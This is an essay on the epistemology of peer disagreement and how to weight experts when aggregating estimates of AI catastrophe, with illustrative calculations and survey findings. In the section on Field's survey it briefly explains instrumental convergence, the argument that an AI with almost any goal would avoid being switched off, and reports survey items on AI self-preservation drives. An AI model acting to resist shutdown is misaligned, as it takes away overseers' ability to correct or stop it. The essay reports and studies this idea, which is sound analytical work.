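Kelly's later paper, *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, assigns numbers to the disagreement. Christensen retells the case in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* and names its two characters Right and Wrong. They regard each other as equally reliable and study the same evidence about a hypothesis. The evidence supports a credence of 0.2. Right arrives at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8, and then they discover that they disagree.

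If they give each other equal weight, both move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that they should make equally large revisions when only one of them had made a mistake. They would also have moved to 0.5 whatever the evidence supported, so the evidence would have stopped mattering once they had formed their opinions. In a companion case, the evidence supports 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They split the difference at 0.8, and Kelly doubts that anyone can acquire a rational belief so easily. Two forecasters who had both overestimated the risk from AI, or both underestimated it, could likewise average their numbers and mistake the result for a considered consensus.

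Kelly later abandoned his earlier paper's suggestion that Right could ignore Wrong. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom declares it unsound. She should lose confidence even though the proof is sound, because she can't be certain that the mistake isn't hers. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, then the first colleague's should lower it a little. Right should therefore end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how strong the original evidence is compared with the evidence that other people's opinions provide.

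Christensen agrees that Right and Wrong are not in the same position, but he thinks this is compatible with compromise. Moving to 0.5 responds to one piece of evidence, the other person's disagreement, and can't be expected to repair earlier mistakes. Wrong is still less than fully rational at 0.5 because he misread the original evidence. Right is roughly where she ought to be, because she read the original evidence correctly and then met further evidence that happened to be misleading, and "respecting misleading evidence is no rational defect".

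The remaining dispute is over whether Right's accuracy entitles her to stop short of 0.5. Kelly thinks it does, because a person who recognizes what the evidence supports is better justified than one who only seems to recognize it, even if both feel equally sure. This is persuasive for a proof, which a competent person can recheck line by line, but less so for AI risk, where the evidence includes experiments on present systems, analogies, and guesses about how governments will behave. Kelly allows that people are sometimes right by luck, and with evidence this loose it would be hard to tell luck from recognition.

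Christensen considers a third person who has read the same evidence as Right and Wrong, has good reason to think herself as reliable as they are, and learns both their opinions. He concedes that she should end up below 0.5, which matters more to an aggregator than to Right. Right can't use her own conclusion to check her own reasoning, so her only outside check is Wrong's dissent. The third person has two outside checks, one of which supports her reading.

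An aggregator who has studied AI risk is in much the same position as this third person. A plain average of the three credences, which counts the aggregator's own reading as one of them, is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.4. (Christensen doesn't endorse averaging as a general rule, but it shows the direction.) Alternatively, the aggregator could leave out their own credence and cut Wrong's weight to 0.1 for having misread the evidence, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Christensen's argument supports counting one's own reading, but not using it to set other people's weights, which requires something like the right-reasons view.

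### Ann and Beth

Elga allows something similar for a different reason, although he thinks we should give our epistemic peers equal weight. Someone is your epistemic peer on a question if you think the two of you are equally likely to be right when you disagree about it. This differs from having equal qualifications, as Kelly's two thinkers did. You can consider a friend clever, honest and well informed and still expect her to be wrong when she disagrees with you.

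If two friends get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, each can judge the other's reliability from her training and past accuracy, without relying on any view about the answer. This is harder for Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, such as the existence of the soul, the ethics of letting some terminally ill infants go untreated, and the place of rights in moral theory. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get abortion wrong and does not count her as a peer. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, learning that Beth disagrees should even make Ann more confident.

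Elga concludes that on many controversial issues, the people one counts as peers "tend to have views that are similar to one's own". He welcomes this because it means that giving peers' views equal weight doesn't require people to suspend judgment on every controversial issue.

The allied questions in the case of AI include how fast capabilities will grow, whether trained systems pursue goals, and whether institutions will respond. These questions are even closer to the disputed one than Ann's are to abortion, because many estimates of the risk are built out of them. Suppose that a catastrophe requires very fast progress, then systems with harmful goals, then a failure to respond in time. The first three rows below are invented, and chosen so that they multiply to the medians of the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied:

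| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities grow very fast | 80% | 30% |
| If so, systems pursue harmful goals | 50% | 4% |
| If so, institutions fail to respond in time | 50% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

An aggregator who ignores the bottom row but judges the experts by the other three has left out only the step of multiplying those three together. Independence, the principle that one should assess a dissenter's reliability without relying on one's own reasoning about the disputed question, would rule out judging the experts by any of the four rows.

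This can strongly affect a panel's aggregate. Suppose there are fifty concerned and fifty skeptical candidates, and a concerned aggregator, without asking about catastrophe, admits only those who share the aggregator's view on at least two of the three allied questions. If concerned candidates agree with the aggregator on each question 80% of the time and skeptics 20% of the time, independently, about 45 of the concerned and 5 of the skeptics get in. With equal weights and the medians above, the panel's aggregate is about 18%. A skeptical aggregator using the same rule gets about 2%.

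Using allied questions is easier to defend when the aggregator looks at how someone argued, not just what they concluded. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines how much weight to give Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of AI catastrophe. Part of its case concerns take-off, the speed at which AI would pass from roughly human ability to something far greater. According to the post, writers who expected a fast take-off had left many counterarguments unaddressed, and a number of people moved toward expecting a slow one after those counterarguments were published. The post does not claim a consensus against fast take-off. A reader who is undecided about the speed can still check whether someone answered an objection, though deciding which objections deserved an answer takes some judgment about the subject.

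To the complaint that he is telling people to listen only to those who already agree with them, Elga answers that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind. His view concerns how much disagreement alone should change our opinions. He adds that people seldom agree with their political or scientific allies about everything, so his view would still require most of us to defer more than we do. An AI researcher who shares an aggregator's expectations about capabilities but not about institutions might be nearly a peer. If so, the aggregator should take the researcher's estimate seriously.

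Another objection is that Ann should not assume she is right about souls and rights, and should treat all these questions as one large dispute. Elga replies that once Ann sets aside so much of her outlook, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but she has also set aside her opinion on whether mathematical ability makes for good moral judgment. Christensen doubts this, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments, which might be enough for some assessment. He suggests that the pressure to compromise weakens gradually as the disagreement widens, because Ann has less left to judge Beth by.

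Christensen's version seems to fit AI better. People who disagree about every row of the table still share a lot, including ordinary statistical standards and often much of their technical training. They can check whether an expert describes a published experiment accurately without agreeing on what it implies about the future. An aggregator can use such checks to compare experts, although the experts may not differ much on them.

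### The correct contrarian cluster

An aggregator could also look at experts' positions on controversies that have little to do with AI. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky (2009) guesses that someone who holds one contrarian opinion is more likely than average to hold others. Some people are contrarian by temperament, but Yudkowsky wants to find those who have looked into a question carefully and can tell when the majority shouldn't be trusted. He proposes polling ten thousand members of the intelligentsia on a long list of contrarian views to see which go together.

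He would locate the trustworthy cluster by using controversies that he considers settled. The positions he treats as correct are atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (roughly, that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality), and the rejection of "p-zombies", hypothetical creatures physically identical to people but without consciousness. One could then, for example, ask a thousand economists about many-worlds and see whether those who firmly accept it forecast the economy differently from the rest.

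Yudkowsky did not think such a poll would settle anything, though if people who passed his test took cold fusion seriously, he would look into it more deeply. He preferred to analyze the arguments themselves, and wrote that "meta should be spice, not meat". He also saw that his three anchors were more like each other than like a question about diet, and that a longer and more varied list would be more likely to contain a mistake. If errors are independent, three anchors that are each 95% likely to be right have about a 14% chance of including at least one mistake, and ten anchors at 90% each have about a 65% chance.

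One advantage of the proposal over judging people by allied questions is that an aggregator's reasons for accepting many-worlds need not depend on any opinion about AI, so the criterion could be neutral in justification. But it is far from neutral in acceptance, as the replies to the post show. One commenter asked how many-worlds could be a "slam dunk" for someone who can't follow the mathematics, when some physicists who can follow it disagree. The reply was that an anchor has to be true but need not be easy, and that respondents could reach the right answer by doing the math or by trusting the right physicists. The aggregator would therefore have to know that many-worlds is true.

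A commenter who had spent years studying interpretations of quantum theory thought Yudkowsky had treated many-worlds and the collapse of the wavefunction as the only serious options, overlooking others such as John Cramer's transactional interpretation. The commenter also said that supporters of many-worlds had not yet agreed on what counts as a world, and wanted more research and more tolerance of rival theories. Someone with that opinion would fail Yudkowsky's test on this anchor, quite possibly because they knew the subject better than he did.

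Other replies concerned what shared answers would reveal. Announcing the anchors encourages people to profess them, and opinions that look contrarian to the public may be conformist within a small group. One commenter said the poll obviously shouldn't use readers of LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had posted the proposal. The same problem affects any attempt to apply the method to AI. If people who accept all three anchors also turned out to worry about AI, good judgment might have led them to both views, or they might have learned both from the same writers. In the second case, Goldman's condition for counting heads implies that their agreement would add little to what those writers had already said.

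### Private judgment and published estimates

Either side can use all of these arguments. On the right-reasons view, only the person who has read the evidence correctly may discount the other, but Wrong also believes he has read it correctly. If Wrong were the aggregator and cut Right's weight to a tenth, he would report 0.74 where Right would report 0.26. Beth can count Ann's mistakes about souls and rights just as Ann counted hers. A skeptic can choose different anchors, such as past predictions of technological doom that did not come true.

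This doesn't refute the right-reasons view as an account of what a person should believe. Kelly accepts that it will often be hard to tell which of two people has judged the evidence better, and that people are extremely fallible about it, but he denies that this makes the two equally justified. Elga describes how to respond to someone given how reliable you think they are, but offers no general method for judging their reliability. He also notes that a person with misleading evidence can reasonably take a wise adviser for a fool. So Ann might be reasonable and still be wrong about Beth. A researcher deciding whether to leave their job and work on AI safety has to act on some view of the arguments, and can hardly avoid trusting people who seem to reason well about them.

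A published aggregate is for people who have not read the evidence, or who have read it and disagree with the aggregator. Kelly himself discusses an outsider who knows only that two equally well-informed people have credences of 0.2 and 0.8. He thinks 0.5 is at least as reasonable for this outsider as any other credence. An outsider who is given 0.26 instead cannot tell whether it came from Right, who would have been improving the estimate, or from Wrong, who had misread some other body of evidence. To find out, the outsider would have to study the evidence, and would then need an aggregate much less.

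An aggregator who has read the arguments closely can still share their own conclusion by publishing the experts' credences, 0.2 and 0.8, alongside their own credence of 0.2 and the reasons for it. A reader who thinks the aggregator misread the evidence can then ignore the aggregator's number. If the aggregator publishes only a weighted average of 0.26, that reader can't remove the aggregator's opinion without knowing how it affected the weights.

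## The case for setting the disputed question aside

An aggregator could keep their own opinion of the risk out of a published estimate by weighting experts for reasons that don't depend on that opinion. This is the idea behind Christensen's principle of Independence. Under this principle, a person deciding whether to revise a belief because someone disagrees should assess the other person's opinion without relying on the reasoning behind that belief.

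Under the principle, an aggregator who believes the risk is high may not discount a professor's opinion on the grounds that the professor is wrong to call it low, and the same applies in reverse to a skeptic. Christensen points out that if such arguments were legitimate, a layperson could use them to dismiss any number of people they consider experts.

### Mental Math

In Christensen's Mental Math case, you and a friend add a 20% tip to a dinner bill, split it evenly, and each work out a share in your head, rounding up to the nearest dollar. You have done this many times, and when you disagreed and checked with a calculator, each of you was right equally often. This time you get $43 and your friend gets $45. Even most opponents of Christensen's view agree that you should now think the two answers about equally likely.

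Suppose the bill was $71.20. Half of that plus the tip is $42.72, so $43 is correct. You still can't cite the $42.72 as evidence that your friend's answer of $45 is wrong. Your friend never mentioned that figure, but it comes from the calculation that may contain the mistake. Independence therefore requires setting aside the reasoning behind a disputed belief as well as the belief itself. An aggregator who ignores an expert's estimate of catastrophe but penalizes the expert for their views on timelines and goals makes much the same mistake as the diner who cites $42.72.

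Mental Math is a difficult case for the right-reasons view, according to which the person who read the evidence correctly may discount the other person's answer. The arithmetic proves that the answer is $43. If you relied fully on that proof when weighing your friend's answer, you would never have reason to doubt your own, however many friends disagreed. Since you should doubt it, Christensen argues, you have to set the arithmetic at least partly aside, even though it is correct.

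### Bootstrapping

Elga argues for giving peers equal weight because, if you could favor your own view, disagreement alone could convince you that you are the better judge. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. You begin by thinking that you are equally good at it, but whenever you disagree, you may reasonably be 70% confident that you are right. If the 70% applies to each race separately, after 20 disagreements you would be about 95% confident that you were right in more than half of them, and after 100 you would be more than 99.99% confident.

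Your friend could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion, and neither of you has checked any results. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Elga considers it absurd even if you did judge the races better, because comparing your verdicts with your friend's gives you no evidence of that. An aggregator does the same thing if they go through a hundred papers by skeptics, decide each time that the author is probably mistaken, and conclude that skeptics have a poor record.

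Independence is consistent with the earlier Bayesian example, in which a skeptical aggregator rightly lowered their trust in an expert who called the risk high. That calculation took the aggregator's opinion of the risk as given. Independence applies when the disagreement itself raises the possibility that this opinion rests on a mistake, because the aggregator can't then use the opinion as evidence of its own soundness.

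The philosopher David Enoch replies that we have to start from our own beliefs because there is nowhere else to start. He would let you lower your confidence in the disputed claim, in your own reliability and, by a larger amount, in your friend's reliability. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, objects that this counts the disagreement twice, once as a sign that you may be mistaken and once as a sign that your friend is. The objection seems too strong as a general rule, since in the Bayesian example one report properly changed the aggregator's view of both the risk and the expert.

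### Careful Checking and facts about a person's reasoning

In another restaurant case, Careful Checking, you work out your share on paper, check it, and repeat it several times on a reliable calculator, getting $43 each time. Your friend appears to do the same and announces $45. Most people think you should stay confident in $43. This appears to violate Independence, because your only evidence that your friend went wrong seems to be your own answer.

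Christensen's explanation is that two people who both checked this carefully would almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened, such as one of you joking, lying or being drunk. You can rule out most of these explanations for yourself, but not for your friend. This matters much more here than in Mental Math. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is one chance in a thousand that your friend is joking or unwell, and you know that you are not. If each of you makes slips in mental arithmetic 5% of the time, knowing this about yourself raises the probability that you are the one who is right from 50% to only about 50.5%. If careful checking reduces the chance of a slip to one in a million, the probability rises to about 99.9%.

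You could have made this whole argument before seeing the bill. It uses facts about your reasoning, such as how often you checked it and whether you were sober, but not the reasoning itself. Elga also lets you consider the circumstances of a disagreement, such as how much coffee each person drank and how much scratch paper they had. If you already believed that your friend would be the one mistaken in 80% of your disagreements in hot weather, you can use that figure when you disagree on a hot day.

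This is hard to extend to AI, where an aggregator might say that an estimate of 0.12%, or of 20%, is so absurd that something must be wrong with whoever gave it. Elga discusses a similar case, in which you think each person owes $28 and your friend says $280. You may favor your own answer if you expected in advance that an answer you found insane would usually be wrong. But if your friend finds your answer equally insane, and past disputes of that kind have gone each way about half the time, you don't have that reason to favor yours. Skeptics and concerned people often find each other's estimates absurd. And no one has checked an estimate of AI catastrophe so carefully that an honest mistake would be a one-in-a-million event. Christensen says that most controversial questions are nothing like Careful Checking.

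### Lord's objection

Christensen combines Independence with the idea that if your independent evidence strongly suggests that someone is as likely to be right as you are, you should give up most of your confidence when they disagree. From these he derives conciliationism, the view that peers who disagree should both revise their opinions substantially. In *From Independence to Conciliationism*, Lord (2013) accepts that the derivation is natural but argues that Independence is false.

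In Lord's main counterexample, you have moved into 10 Maple Street, where mail keeps arriving for a former tenant called Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there. You can dismiss her belief because you know who lives in your own apartment, but Independence requires you to set that reasoning aside. A defender of Independence could reply that you may still say you have more evidence than Priscilla. Lord finds this bizarre, and compares it to having a referee who stays quiet while you say that you have more evidence, then blows a whistle as soon as you start listing it.

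Lord then tries limiting the principle to people who have the same evidence and consider each other equally reliable. He argues against this version by imagining a roommate who toured the same apartment and signed the same lease but thinks Adams lives there. Lord holds that the evidence about the apartment is enough to dismiss the roommate's belief, without asking whether he is drunk. He expects conciliationists to dispute this, and he claims to have refuted only the attempt to derive conciliationism from Independence, not conciliationism itself.

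The roommate is easy to dismiss because the evidence is overwhelming, which isn't true of the evidence about AI catastrophe. The mail sorter is more relevant, because some people working on AI have seen test results that others haven't. Justin argues that Independence should exclude only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. His example is a colleague who denies that the Black Death happened. If you and the colleague are equals on commonly known history, you can't appeal to it to dismiss him, but you can appeal to an article he hasn't read. Justin admits that it isn't clear where common knowledge ends, or what you should do if the colleague has read the article too.

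The referee's behavior makes more sense for a published aggregate than Lord allows. Both sides can verify that an expert has seen unreleased safety tests, though they may disagree completely about what the tests show. Both sides can therefore assess an aggregator's reason for giving the expert extra weight if the reason is that the expert has seen the tests, but not if it is that the expert interpreted them correctly.

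### Many disagreements at once

People who disagree about AI catastrophe usually disagree about much else too. In a case Christensen adapts from Kelly, you attend a graduate seminar in meteorology with a stranger whose first remarks seem sensible. The two of you disagree about one claim, and you become less confident in it. Then you disagree about another, and eventually about dozens of largely unrelated claims. It seems wrong that you should lose confidence in all of them.

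Christensen explains this with almanacs. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of their claims, and 1% come from a careless publisher and are right about 1%. You are sure that yours is one of the good ones, but you know nothing about the stranger's. For yes-or-no claims on which the almanacs err independently, the probabilities work out as follows:

| Claims checked, all in disagreement | Stranger's almanac is a bad one | Yours is right about the first claim |
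|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.7% |

One disagreement lowers your confidence in the first claim from 98% to 60%, and two more restore it. This doesn't violate Independence, because you never assume that your almanac is right about any particular claim. You use only the number of disagreements and your prior confidence that your almanac is not one of the bad ones.

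The almanac example applies to a skeptic who disagrees with a concerned aggregator about timelines, goals and institutions only if those claims are largely independent of each other. A single difference of outlook may explain all the disagreements about AI. If the three claims are always true or false together, three disagreements provide no more evidence than one, and the aggregator stays at 60%. The example also requires that bad almanacs be rare and that the aggregator have good reason to think their own isn't one of them. Neither camp in the AI debate is a tiny fringe, so an aggregator from either one would need other evidence that the opposing camp is the unreliable one.

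### When too little is left to judge by

If a dispute covers everything an aggregator might use to assess the other person, Independence requires the aggregator to set all of it aside. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, discusses someone who believes the world will end tomorrow because a clairvoyant read it in tea leaves. You disagree with this person about whether the world will end tomorrow, about what would count as evidence, and perhaps about whether science or mysticism describes the world more accurately. Once you set all this aside, you have almost no evidence left that the believer is unreliable.

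Vavova points out that you also have almost no way to show that the believer is your peer, which explains why you have less reason to compromise as a disagreement gets wider. She therefore thinks you should give more weight to a friend who shares your moral outlook and disagrees only about abortion, less to someone like Elga's Beth, and very little to a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about every moral question.

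What you should do when you have little independent evidence either way depends on a default. Christensen compares two, and Vavova names them:

- Under the No Independent Reason principle, you must move toward the other person's opinion unless you have good independent reason to think that you are more likely to be right.
- Under the Good Independent Reason principle, you must move toward it only insofar as you have good independent reason to think that the other person is at least as likely to be right as you are.

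Christensen and Vavova both prefer the Good Independent Reason principle. Under the other principle, a stranger who disagreed with you about everything could oblige you to give up almost all your beliefs, because you would have no undisputed grounds for defending them. Nathan King, another philosopher, objects that a belief can hardly be rational if you have no idea whether you are better placed than the person who rejects it. Vavova replies that this worry would arise even if nobody disagreed with you. A theory of disagreement should identify when another person's dissent is evidence that you are mistaken, and dissent from a stranger who shares none of your standards is not such evidence.

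### Two defaults, two lists of experts

An aggregator drawing up a list of experts faces the same choice. One default keeps everyone whom the aggregator has no independent reason to think unreliable, and the other admits only people whom the aggregator has good independent reason to think reliable. Consider an invented pool of 130 candidates, sorted without reference to anyone's views on the risk:

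| Independent evidence | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Good reason to think them reliable | 20 | 10 |
| Little evidence either way | 20 | 70 |
| Good reason to think them unreliable | 5 | 5 |

The first default produces a list of 40 concerned people and 80 skeptics. If each person counts equally and is assigned their group's median from Rosenberg and colleagues, 20% for the concerned and 0.12% for the skeptics, the average is 6.7%. The second default produces a list of 20 concerned people and 10 skeptics, and the average is 13.4%. The skeptics' share falls in this pool because many of them have never written about the subject, so the aggregator has little of their work to check. In a pool where most of the people with checkable work were skeptics, the second default would lower the estimate instead.

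Vavova's argument counts against the first default here too, because that default would keep the believer in tea leaves on the list. But the second default creates a problem for an aggregator that it doesn't create for an individual. Vavova suggests that when the Good Independent Reason principle doesn't settle a case, an individual may be able to keep their earlier belief. An aggregator who has promised not to use their own opinion can't do that, and leaving someone off the list gives them a weight of zero. The aggregator could give each of the 90 little-known candidates a small weight, but the choice of weight would also affect the result.

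### Treating a person as an instrument

In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen tries to say more exactly what it means to set reasoning aside. He describes Alicia, who hears two facts about some people's birthdays, correctly infers a third, and is 99% confident in it. She then learns that someone slipped her a drug that makes people get such problems wrong 30% of the time. Alicia should lower her confidence to about 70%, by treating her certainty as a reading from an instrument that is right 70% of the time and asking how likely the conclusion is given that reading.

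Christensen proposes setting aside the direct bearing of all the evidence on the disputed question. The evidence then counts only indirectly, through the fact that a person of a certain reliability reached a certain credence from it. This helps show how the same evidence can be usable for one purpose and off limits for another. If your friend is bad at sums with sevens in them and the restaurant bill contains three sevens, you may use the figures on the bill as a reason to doubt your friend, but not to redo the disputed sum. The proposal also helps when nobody can separate the evidence on a question from everything else people know. Christensen's example is the dispute over whether volcanoes or a meteor killed the dinosaurs, which draws on geology, biology and astronomy.

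An aggregator could treat each expert this way, asking how likely AI catastrophe is given that someone with this training and these habits puts the probability at 20%. Alicia can answer the equivalent question because she has taken the drug before and knows her error rate. Nobody has an error rate for predictions of AI catastrophe, so the aggregator has to estimate reliability from whatever other facts remain.

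Christensen suggests that people are entitled to some default trust in their own thinking where such facts are scarce. Without it, they could hardly form beliefs. This may be sound advice for an individual, but it can't justify a published set of weights, because readers who disagree with the aggregator are equally entitled to trust themselves.

### A professor and a safety researcher

Suppose an aggregator must weigh a skeptical machine-learning professor, who puts the risk at 0.12%, against a concerned safety researcher, who puts it at 20%. The aggregator sets aside both estimates, along with the two experts' views on how fast capabilities will grow, whether AI systems will pursue harmful goals, and whether institutions will respond in time. The aggregator may still use facts like these, which are invented:

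| | Skeptical professor | Concerned researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Own experiments | Other laboratories reproduced 18 of 20 | Other laboratories reproduced 4 of 5 |
| Summaries of ten published safety papers | Six accurate | Ten accurate |
| Arithmetic | Stated steps multiply to the stated total | Stated steps multiply to a different total, which the researcher later corrected |
| Care taken | Gave the estimate during a short interview | Spent a month on it |
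| Opponents' arguments | Can state them in a form opponents accept | Can't yet do so |

Someone with no opinion about AI catastrophe could fill in this table. The arithmetic row is allowed because it concerns only whether an expert's numbers are consistent with each other, which an aggregator could check even while rejecting all of them. The aggregator can also keep evidence about the experts' knowledge and motives, as long as it isn't inferred from their estimates.

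Plenty of information remains, but the aggregator still has to decide how much each row matters. Skill at experiments matters more if the danger depends mainly on how training shapes a system, while familiarity with safety papers matters more if it depends on arguments that no experiment has yet tested. Elga raised the same difficulty about Ann's assessment of Beth. Two aggregators could choose weights using the same facts, without looking at the experts' conclusions, and still get different results. One who thinks the experiments matter most might give the professor three quarters of the weight and get 5.1%, while one who thinks the reading matters most might give the researcher three quarters and get 15.0%.

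Strong feelings can also distort these judgments. Christensen describes a man called Isaac, who loathes his country's president and believes he is a habitual liar. Isaac knows that his loathing may affect this belief, but it may also affect how he assesses his own reliability and the people who disagree with him, so he can't judge those coolly either. Christensen thinks this should make Isaac less confident, but admits that he doesn't know how to state the correction in general. An aggregator who cares a great deal about AI risk could ask somebody else to fill in the table with the estimates hidden, and could fix the importance of each row before seeing how the experts compare on it. That would stop the aggregator from adjusting the rows to suit a favorite, though their view of the risk could still influence which rows seemed important.

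## Are skeptics uninformed and alarmed researchers biased?

An aggregator with no opinion about AI catastrophe could still find out what each expert has read and what each stands to gain. The two camps most often criticize each other on these same points. Concerned people complain that skeptics haven't read the relevant work, while skeptics complain that concerned people have persuaded one another or have jobs that depend on the concern. Surveys and forecasting projects have produced some evidence on both charges, but not enough to justify how confidently people make them.

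### What AI experts know about AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to look for evidence of ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked in machine learning for at least a year or had published a peer-reviewed paper, and about one in ten replied. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the survey.

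Respondents rated their own familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The last column gives the share who had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it:

| Idea | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
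| Markov random fields | A way to model many quantities that depend on their neighbors | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% |
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
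| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals call for similar means, such as gaining resources | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser | 77% |

Only 21% of Field's respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The idea is a step in many arguments for concern. An AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

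People who knew the safety ideas were somewhat more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Similarly, 29% of those familiar with instrumental convergence thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

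Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but it seems weaker than that. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation shows that one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

A handful of people may account for most of even this correlation. The average scores that Field reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements about risk. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. Suppose these seven also averaged 3.6 out of 4 for familiarity with instrumental convergence, and the other seventy or so respondents averaged 1.1. The gap between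 the two groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.2 by itself, even if knowing the idea made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

### Whether knowledge causes concern

Worry about AI can also lead researchers to study it. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 researchers are worried before they have studied it, and 40% of them go on to do so, compared with 15% of the other 700. If studying changes nobody's mind, 53% of those who studied will be worried, compared with 23% of those who didn't. A survey taken afterwards would make it look as if studying had persuaded many researchers to worry.

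One part of Field's survey could separate cause from effect because it assigned reading at random. Each respondent got one of four short passages: a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and the reading took them less than five minutes. An experiment that small and brief could have detected only a large and sudden effect, so we can learn little from it about what a month of study would do.

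The test's content is also a problem. People who worry about AI developed much of the safety vocabulary, so testing for it partly measures how much time someone has spent with them. A skeptic might have tested for other knowledge, such as the history of overoptimistic predictions about AI or the practical obstacles to killing everyone on Earth.

The machine-learning half of the list is the nearest thing in the survey to such a test, and it gives the opposite result. Respondents who knew Markov random fields were more likely to agree that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. The correlation was 0.28, while knowing instrumental convergence had no significant relationship with that statement. A skeptic could conclude that people worry because they don't understand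 machine learning, and would be making the same leap as Field. (The opinion itself has aged badly since the survey, so knowing more statistics evidently did not make these respondents better at predicting AI progress.)

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that avoids the vocabulary problem by asking how much they had thought about the subject. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and those who had thought about it little or very little gave 5%. This difference is in the same direction as Field's result. But 5% is about forty times the 0.12% that the skeptics gave Rosenberg and colleagues, so a simple lack of thought probably doesn't explain very low estimates. The researchers who had thought more also gave a higher median probability that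 highly capable AI would turn out extremely well, at 15% compared with 10%.

AI researchers look more ignorant when the question is more specialized. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine-learning researchers about AI safety in general. Only 3% had never come across it, and 68% wanted the field to give it higher priority. Someone can take the problem seriously without having heard the phrase "instrumental convergence". 51% of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the phrase means.

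### Trammell's filter

Informed people can come to agree with each other even if they are wrong. The economist Philip Trammell has described how this happens when the case for a view consists of several arguments and people stop listening once one of them fails to convince them. People who find the first argument weak leave, while those who like it raise their remaining objections, hear the next argument in reply, and again either stay or leave.

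Suppose there are five arguments, each of which persuades 60% of the people who hear it. Starting with 1,000 people:

| Argument | Hear it | Accept it | Stop listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

Only 13% of the original group reach the fifth argument, and 60% of those accept all five. An observer who polls the people familiar with the whole case will therefore find a majority in favor. If all 1,000 people had heard all five arguments, only 8% would have accepted them all.

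The believers in this example will also feel that their opponents argue badly. Of the 922 people who end up unconvinced, 870 left before hearing the last argument, each over an objection that every believer has rejected. Since the objections are spread over five steps, most people who hear any one argument will think the skeptics who rejected it were wrong. None of this depends on whether the conclusion is true.

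When the opening argument is less persuasive, fewer skeptics hear the whole case. If it persuaded only 20% of hearers, 43 people would reach the fifth argument and 26 of them would believe everything. Believers would still make up 60% of those who reached it, but only 17 skeptics would know the whole case, instead of 52.

These numbers are based on the assumption that accepting one argument has no bearing on whether a person accepts the next. If the same 600 people would accept all five, perhaps because the arguments are sound and those people can follow them, then 60% of the whole group would be convinced however many arguments everyone heard, and the filter would distort nothing. The case for concern about AI presumably lies somewhere between these two extremes, but nobody has measured where.

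The model also implies that believers should be easy to shake. The 78 believers have no special attachment to the conclusion, so if they met a new objection and the argument against it was as good as the previous five, 31 of them would stop believing. People who hold unusual views are rarely so flexible. If committed believers in AI catastrophe are also hard to shake, something besides the filter must be keeping them committed, which could be good evidence or loyalty.

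One common reply is that many critics did stay to the end and still argued badly. A reader who discussed the filter online recalled holding back from worrying about AI because clever people can make a false case sound convincing. Over four years, this reader found that critics' responses mostly failed to address the main points, which was one reason the reader came to take the risk more seriously.

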